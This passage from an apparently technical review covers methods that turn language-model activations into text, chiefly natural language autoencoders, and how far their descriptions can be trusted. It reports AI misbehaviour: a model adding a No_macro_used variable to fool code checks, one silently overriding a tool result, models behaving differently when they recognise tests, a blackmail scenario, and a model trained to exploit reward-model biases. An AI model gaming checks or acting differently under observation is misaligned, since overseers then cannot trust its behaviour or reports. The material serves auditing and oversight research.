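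If neurons turn out to be good units, tracing will no longer need a second network, and the error nodes caused by that network's mistakes will disappear. Tracing will still leave unexplained why the model attends to one word rather than another, and the random draw between passes will remain. So far, neurons look competitive with trained tools but not clearly better. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

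## Translating activations into sentences

Someone who has traced a decision through features or neurons still has to work out what each one stands for. Researchers have also tried to translate activations directly into words. The first tools produced one word at a time, and the newest write several paragraphs about a single activation.

### From single words to answers

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, borrows the model's own last step, the matrix W_U that turns the top-layer activation into token scores. It applies this matrix to an activation h from a lower layer:

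p = softmax(W_U h)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so p shows which tokens the model would rank as most likely if it stopped at that layer. When GPT-2 is given "We train GPT-3, an aut", its predictions at earlier layers include an ending that would make "autoreceptor", and later layers converge on "autoregressive".

The method often fails in the lower layers. On one passage, it gave no interpretable predictions below layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) fixed this by learning a separate correction for each layer. But both versions can only rank possible next tokens. If an activation encodes that the user seems upset, neither will show it unless "upset" is a likely next token.

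*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) got whole phrases by having the model interpret its own activations. The method records an activation on one prompt, inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X", and lets the model continue. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", activations from successive layers produced text about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

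The second prompt contains none of the original text, so anything specific to that text must have come through the activation. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned that the layers after the insertion can add information. If the model writes "king of Macedon", the activation may have encoded the title, or only the name, with those layers adding the title. Every later method in this family has the same problem.

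Patchscopes also relies on a model interpreting an activation in a place where it never received one in training. *LatentQA*, by Pan and colleagues, addresses this by training a model for the task, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. A commercial language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about its effects. The researchers run the target model with the instruction, record its activations and train a second model to answer the questions from those activations.

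Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models, which they call activation oracles, on a wider mix of about a million examples. Besides Pan's questions, the oracles learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, and to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. To insert a recorded activation v at a placeholder whose own activation is h, they scale v to the same length as h and add it:

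h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On models that followed a hidden encoded instruction, the lead was only 59% to 52%.

The secret word was in neither the prompt nor the reply, so the oracle could not have recovered it by reconstructing the text. In another experiment, the target model had learned facts about 100 invented people in training, such as their favourite foods and sports. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The open target models got over 80% right when asked directly. They may retrieve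 a person's favourite food only once someone asks about food, in which case the activations for the name would not contain it.

Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong and don't signal their uncertainty, since nothing in training taught them to.

### From an activation to text and back

Researchers need questions with known answers to train an oracle, but nobody knows what a correct description of most activations would be. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method.

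An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and describes it in under 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads the description, without access to the activation or the original text, and outputs a list of numbers. It has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from.

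Write h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstruction. Training tries to make this squared distance small on average:

‖h − AR(z)‖²

To compute it, one subtracts the two lists entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. The result means little without a baseline, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

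FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average and 1 if they are perfect.

Suppose there are just two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from both. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.3) for the first and (0.4, 0.9) for the second, the squared errors are 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. Their mean is 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

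The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The team released an NLA for layer 20 of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, which scores 0.752. These scores measure how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

The verbalizer and reconstructor begin as copies of the target, which has never received an inner-layer activation as input, so without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense. The team therefore began with a warm start. They cut off pieces of text at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the remaining text. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

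Reinforcement learning then repeats three steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into numbers, and training adjusts it to bring them closer to the original activation.
3. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small errors.

Training doesn't change the target model. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of training on 16 high-end processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

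### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in a human language. The verbalizer could write "teapot" whenever an activation encodes deception and still score very well, as long as the reconstructor learned what "teapot" meant. It could also score well by copying out the original text and leaving the reconstructor to compute the activation from it, which would reveal nothing about what the model had done with the text.

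The warm start is the main protection, because reinforcement learning then begins with a verbalizer that already writes coherent summaries. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The team also reduces the verbalizer's reward as its word probabilities move away from where the warm start left them. Descriptions are shorter than the texts used in training, so they can't reproduce the whole input, though they sometimes quote sentences from it.

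Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow over training. This is good evidence that the information isn't hidden in word choice or order. It doesn't rule out a code in which "teapot" stands for something unrelated to teapots, because *théière* would work just as well. A false statement can also help the reconstructor if the verbalizer makes it consistently.

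The warm start also shaped the style of the descriptions. The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ended, and the team admits that this "deliberately leads the witness". *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an online commentary, argues that the descriptions therefore sound like an inner monologue partly because of Opus 4.5's idea of how a model's thoughts should read. That seems right, so a description's thought-like style is no evidence that the model had the thought.

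During reinforcement learning, the descriptions got better at revealing facts that the researchers already knew and expected the activations to encode. They improved on all five tests of this, although on one the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that just read the input would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that training improves the descriptions, but not that the descriptions contain anything beyond what is in the transcript.

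### Four cases and their checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's descriptions in several ways, most directly by editing one and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

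They then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team used the difference between them, Δ, to steer the model at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the edit. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the planning.

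The result shows that the description captured something that influences the rhyme. But the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whether or not it had a plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede the conversation) includes a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model nearly always answers with an even number and never mentions the reward. Without the line of code, it always gives an odd number. The NLA's descriptions mention that even numbers earn a reward and that the request might be a test.

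The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference at a single token of the system prompt. Odd answers became much more common, and steering in a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence than the rhyme example that the description captured something the model's choice depended on, because the edit doesn't name any number for the model to repeat. But the behaviour changes with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

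The NLA also described apparent thoughts about grading in a less artificial setting. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to True. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", while the written reasoning didn't mention a checker. The variable is suspicious by itself, but no experiment like the one with odd numbers supports the claim about the model's intent.

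In a third case, the check came from the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that got a reply in Russian mentioned vodka, an apparent cue. The descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In all five such conversations they looked at, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

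This made the team suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. A model could learn from such examples to guess the user's "real" language from faint cues. The team searched the data and found some. This finding strongly supports the explanation because the search didn't depend on the NLA, but only retraining without those examples would show that they caused the behaviour.

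In the last case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to run code to solve it, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output.

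The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the part about arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether "deception" fairly describes anything in the model.

### How to read a description

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For the couplet about the carrot, one quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was nowhere in the prompt. To measure the problem, the team ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about that text. The Decoder reports that claims about general themes were correct about 64% of the time, and claims about specific details, such as quotations, only 24% of the time. False claims were usually still related to the text's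 subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention.

The researchers' own practice comes down to a few rules:

- Read for themes, and don't rely on individual details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.
- Check any claim about the text against the text.
- Confirm a finding with an independent method before trusting it.

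They also tried using the reconstructor to check whether claims were true, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to determine whether a given claim was true.

All the evidence for these rules comes from claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Auditors mostly care about claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which can't be checked that way. The rules may work for those claims too, but we can't assume so. If the verbalizer's mistakes tend to stay close to the topic of the text, it might output "the model suspects a test" when the text merely looks like a test. Checking whether the claim repeats across neighbouring tokens wouldn't expose that mistake, because those tokens come from the same text.

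NLAs take a lot of compute to run. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens, and the team considers much longer transcripts impractical. An NLA also reads one layer at one position at a time, so it can't show how information from different layers combines.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, behave better in safety tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually detect it by looking for places where the model writes that it might be in a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned being tested, but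 the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this is, the team picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to being in a test, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. The team counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to being in a test. Under this rule, if one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by chance, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049.

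No one can look up what the model believed, so the team tested the measurement in three ways. Each time, they changed something that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measurement changed accordingly.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this rate as a rough noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. Fifty coding sessions are too few to fix the noise floor precisely, so rates just above 5% are weak evidence, but the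 difference between 26% and under 1% is large.

In the second approach, steering, the team computed a direction from the difference between activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't. On six evaluations, steering towards test awareness raised its measured rate and steering away lowered it, including on exams where the model never mentioned a test.

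The third was to make the prompts more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab and wanted to know what it was. The measured rate stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations changed this way, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

The measurement moved as predicted each time, as expected if it tracks the model's belief. But two of the three comparisons also changed the text, and a verbalizer that described exam-like text as an exam would produce the same pattern even if the model had no such belief. Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but it inserts a direction associated with being tested into the activations and then shows that a tool for reading activations can find it. Together, the results make a reasonable case that the NLA detects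 something related to tests that the model doesn't write down. They are weaker evidence that the model suspects it is being tested, and they don't show that whatever the NLA detects affected the model's behaviour.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The NLA described only fifty tokens from a response that runs to thousands, but even its descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

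### An auditing game

Auditing a model is harder than measuring a property chosen in advance, because the auditor may not know what to look for. The team tested this on the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in reward models. The model had learned about the biases from invented documents describing a study by Oxford researchers. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor and succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

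When the auditor couldn't search the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The Decoder describes the success rate for talking to the model or using a sparse autoencoder as essentially zero. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but the auditor didn't find one for the idea that connected them.

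The NLA's training text contained none of the documents about the fictional study. However, its verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already held what that model had learned. Training apparently taught the verbalizer to express that knowledge. This is a legitimate method, since an auditor can copy any model whose weights they have, but the information may not all have come from the activation.

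Whether an NLA helped depended on which training data the auditors could search. When they had all of it, an NLA still raised the win rate. When they had only the text from the first stage of training, the NLA gave no benefit, because searching for "reward model" turned up the fictional study almost at once. These auditors even did better than those with all the data, who mostly searched the later stages, which didn't contain the study.

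The NLA's success also depended on which layer it read. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way up often mentioned particular habits but not the biases behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier study to guide the choice of layer, and might have to train NLAs at several.

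Even in the best case, the auditor failed more than five times out of six. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect odd habits to the underlying cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. The win rates can't be compared with those from earlier studies of the same model, because the team used a different auditor and extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's activations.

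### Asking a question or reading a description

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, while an NLA describes the activation without being given a question. Asking a question is more convenient when the researcher knows what they want to find, but the question also hints at the answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian might say yes because the question suggests it, or because the rest of the activation makes that a sensible guess.

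As with an innocent-looking chain of thought, the value of a yes depends on how often it also appears when the true answer is no. To use invented numbers, suppose an oracle answers yes to this question in 90% of cases where the model represents the user as Russian and in 60% of cases where it doesn't. A yes then raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If an NLA mentions Russian in 30% of the first group and 1% of the second, it misses most of the cases, but a mention raises the odds by a factor of 30. A tool that often misses what the model represents can therefore still provide better evidence than one that always answers.

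Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the problem when they retrained NLA verbalizers to answer questions. Rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. In one case, they asked an oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about getting past an electronic lock, and the oracle made up an explanation about how easy a brand name was to remember. They found such inventions harder to spot than an NLA's because the oracle could use the question to make its answer sound relevant.

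Asking the target model directly has other drawbacks. If researchers ask it afterwards whether a transcript came from a test, it can reread the whole transcript and notice clues it missed while writing. It may also answer dishonestly. A verbalizer sees only one activation, so the team expects it to have less evidence for such inferences. Its training also rewards it for describing the activation, regardless of what the target would prefer to say. Both points are plausible, but the team presents the first as speculation, and the second depends on the reconstruction score rewarding honest descriptions, which isn't guaranteed.

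Suggestion can also influence an unprompted description. The verbalizer is prompted to write four or five pieces of text about the activation, and it learned during the warm start what such pieces usually contain. The description can also omit the one property a researcher cares about, so an omission is weak evidence that the property is absent. In the Russian case, the description was useful because it raised the user's native language, which nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers could then have used an oracle to test the idea on many more conversations, as long as they included some where the answer should have been no.

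## Whether the translations recover reasoning or reconstruct the context

Suppose a model answers a word problem about 15 hikers who each need 3 bottles of water, and an NLA's description of its activation includes the step 15 × 3 = 45. The description would be the same whether the activation contained that multiplication or only the subject of the problem and the answer the model was about to give. In the second case, the verbalizer would have filled in the step, since it is a language model and can do the multiplication itself.

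NLAs could plausibly be reconstructing the context rather than recovering the model's reasoning. The verbalizer started from Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts, and Anthropic then trained it to write text from which the activation could be accurately reconstructed. A good guess at the prompt and the likely output could provide much of the information needed for that, even if the accompanying account of the reasoning is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

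If a model makes an odd mistake that nobody would guess from the question and the answer, and the description names it, the verbalizer probably read it from the activation rather than guessing it from the context. Researchers can also have another model invent descriptions from the prompt and test whether those descriptions reconstruct the activation as well as the verbalizer's do. Another test is to look for facts that are in the activation but can't be worked out from the transcript.

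### Maths problems without written working

In 2026, researchers tried the first two of these with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models about 900 maths problems from school competitions and made them answer immediately, so that any working had to happen in the activations. Each model's NLA described the activation at the last position before the answer. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the researchers took the median.

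Most of the problems were too hard for Gemma, which got 15% right, and Llama, which got 18%, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest, of which each model got 45 right. The Qwen descriptions were of little use. The table shows the results for Gemma and Llama on the 123 problems.

| What the description contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
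|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Mentioning the answer is weak evidence that a description recovered the reasoning, because the descriptions often list several candidate numbers. Gemma correctly answered 2 when asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). One of the best descriptions came from this problem and included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer. The value 14/7 appears in neither the question nor the answer, which suggests that the verbalizer read it from the activation. But the verbalizer may have recovered the two points without writing them down and calculated 14/7 itself.

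The descriptions contained much more reasoning before right answers than before wrong ones. The rival hypothesis predicts this, since it is easier to invent working that leads to a right answer. But an NLA that reported only real reasoning could produce the same pattern if the models were mostly guessing on the problems they got wrong.

Mistakes should be more revealing, but of Gemma's 763 wrong answers across the full set, only two had descriptions that named a mistake that plausibly explained the answer. In one of these two problems, the task was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, meaning not prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description referred to Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and the smallest of them is 561.

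Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the question and the wrong answer, so finding it in the description may not be a real discovery. When Gemma was asked to make up descriptions from the same information, 3 out of 10 mentioned Carmichael numbers. The researchers also replaced the mistake in the description with the right idea and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, and Gemma then answered 6. Across 65 problems, however, a problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit taken at random from another problem did so in 10, so almost any disturbance to the activation seems to have worked about as well. In the odd-number experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, random directions had less effect than the edited description.

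The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B. When the oracle could read the activations from the text of the problem, it wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong. Without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, when Qwen3 had to divide 128 students into teams of eight, the oracle wrote that the model was dividing 32 by 8. This is strong evidence that the oracle was making up reasoning from what it inferred the question to be. NLAs may not do the same, since their descriptions of the problem text contained hardly any reasoning.

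The maths results don't show that NLAs for larger models would fail. Small models may do little reasoning in their activations, which would leave an NLA little to recover. These NLAs also read a layer about two-thirds of the way up, where the model may not yet have computed an answer. In a preliminary check, probes at Gemma's last layer predicted the first token of its answer about 80% of the time, but probes at the NLA's layer did no better than always guessing "1".

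### Why an average can beat a description

For the comparison with invented descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a problem and ten examples of NLA descriptions, then wrote its own descriptions without access to the activation. A single attempt usually gave a worse reconstruction than the NLA's description, but the best of ten attempts gave one as good.

Choosing the best of ten guesses uses the activation, because the guesses have to be compared to find which comes closest to it. But a choice among ten options supplies at most log₂ 10 bits of information, or about 3.3. The NLA's descriptions therefore carry some information that a single guess from the problem lacks, but their reconstruction score is not evidence that they contain the model's hidden reasoning.

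An even simpler baseline was to always guess the average direction of the last-position activations across the maths problems. This reconstructed these activations better than the Qwen NLA did, even though the NLA has an FVE, the usual score, of about 0.75 on ordinary text. This is possible because FVE compares the NLA with the average over text of all kinds. The maths prompts share a subject and a format, so their activations are much more alike.

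Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations from ordinary text have an average squared distance of 1 from their overall mean, and that the NLA's average squared error is 0.25. Its FVE is then 0.75. If the activations for maths problems lie only 0.1 from their own mean, always guessing that mean gives an error of 0.1. An NLA that still has an error of 0.25 would have an FVE on these problems of

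1 − 0.25/0.1 = −1.5

The NLA is no less accurate than before, but its errors are now larger than the differences it has to detect.

The researchers then varied only the price in a single problem about how many cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar. This time the average beat all three NLAs. For the original price of 24 cents, Gemma's NLA described dividing a dollar by 25 cents, and Llama's described dividing 166 by 4.

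A description can still respond to a difference smaller than its overall error, just as a clock that is an hour slow still shows that ten minutes have passed. Gemma's reconstructions changed correctly with the price of the soup, Llama's did so slightly, and Qwen's apparently didn't. But the errors are too large to support the argument that a detail must be in the description because the reconstruction would be impossible without it.

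### Useful descriptions with unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a reader can learn something from a description and whether its claims are supported. In the first test, a language model saw only the description. It had to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the text's true continuation from ten options. In the second, a judge saw both the text and the description, split the description into separate claims and checked each one.

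For the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet the reader answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text correctly and picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

One example shows how both can be true. The original text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives someone's full name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Gellell, then calls the person Tracy Ellzell. All the names are wrong, but a reader can tell that the text is about somebody's real name.

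An "unsupported" claim can still be true. The judge checked claims against the text before the activation, so a correct statement about something the model was planning could count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often NLAs are wrong about a model's reasoning, but they do show that the text doesn't support most of the claims a reader could check against it.

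Training doesn't reduce confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to, because deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they found no decrease. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Their index, which combines unsupported claims with writing defects, correlated with reconstruction quality (FVE) at 0.78 to 0.96.

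These findings differ less than they seem. Writing defects account for part of the rise in the index, and the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points. The original finding was also about Anthropic's own NLAs, not the retrained ones. Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other, so the result doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation. But neither study found that the descriptions became more truthful.

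Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026) tested this more directly by changing the warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5 7B to produce only implausible statements before reinforcement learning. Afterward, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports their FVEs as 0.68 and 0.70, respectively. Even in the normal NLA, the share of claims that a judge found plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. A high reconstruction score is therefore no reason to believe a description.

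### A reward for narrowing the possibilities

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is how reconstruction rewards information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain point in opposite directions. Whatever direction the reconstructor guesses, its average squared error is 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

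In general, if activations and guesses both have length 1, the smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description z. A description that narrows the possibilities without changing their average can't improve the score.

Flow-NLA, the remedy that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

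x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here h is the activation (rescaled for training), ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of each the copy contains. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose between them. The verbalizer's reward combines the results over many noise levels, from almost no noise to almost pure noise.

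The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that the same team trained.

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Questions about the text answered correctly | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
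| Apertus 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points with little change in how much a reader could learn about the text. Readers did slightly worse at predicting whether two of the models would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better for the third. Most claims were still unsupported, which isn't surprising because the new reward doesn't check whether claims are true either. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs could explain some of the improvement.

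### Telling a true account from a near miss

A description with some false claims might still be enough for an overseer if it helps them choose between two accounts of what the model is doing. Denamganaï examines this using ideas from emergent communication, the study of the languages AI agents develop when trained to cooperate. Such agents can settle on private meanings that work between them but mislead everyone else.

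A verbalizer that wrote "teapot" for deception would be using such a code, and Denamganaï proves that the reconstruction score can't detect one. Write AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, and let σ be any rule that swaps texts one for one. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The reconstructions stay exactly the same, so the score does too. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs develop such codes, and Denamganaï's experiments suggest that codes don't explain the poor results below.

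In the first experiment, a language model wrote short, true accounts of about 95 conversations, then altered one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false versions. Another language model read the NLA's description and tried to pick out the true account. Some false versions are easy to reject without any evidence, so Denamganaï also measured how well the reader did with a description of the wrong conversation. If that baseline is B and the score with the right description is S, the gain is

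(S − B) / (1 − B)

For the Qwen2.5 7B NLA, S was 0.615 and B was 0.563, a gain of 12%, compared with about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. A reader with the transcript gained 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. They therefore convey the general subject but lose most of the details that separate a true account from a close but false one.

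That experiment concerns facts an overseer could look up in the transcript. The second experiment is closer to what NLAs are for. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and without writing any reasoning. Sometimes the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcript shows a hint followed by the hinted answer in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate run without the hint.

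A probe on the activation just before the answer partly separated the two cases. On two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 Qwen or 630 Gemma descriptions mentioned a hint, and no method of reading them gained more than 8%. Text from an activation oracle and the logit lens was no better.

This is the clearest case of a translation missing something that drove the model's decision and left a trace in the activation. It covers only two fairly small models, with one NLA each, and the NLA read a single position, which Denamganaï chose because the probe worked best there. Descriptions of other positions might mention the hint. The oracle was also trained to answer specific questions, but it received only a general request to describe the text.

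Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, give a reason to look at other positions. They showed Gemma 4 E4B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters stories about moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and Gemma's from 76.2% to 72.6%. They searched 500 responses from each model and found that the DeepSeek model acknowledged the suggestion in 113 and Gemma in 4.

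To find where the suggestion had its effect, they kept a written response fixed and compared the probabilities of each next token with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small network to turn one set of probabilities into the other by editing the activations halfway up the model. The most important edits were often at the words of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Edits at Gemma's four-space indents were in the top 5% almost a third of the time. In one story about a delayed flight, an edit at an indent made Gemma more likely to write that the attendants had treated the author unfairly.

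The network produces the edits, and they may not match how the model works, so Im and colleagues also copied activations between runs of the original model. They conclude that the question and filler tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. An auditor with an NLA would have little reason to read an indent, and describing every token takes a lot of compute.

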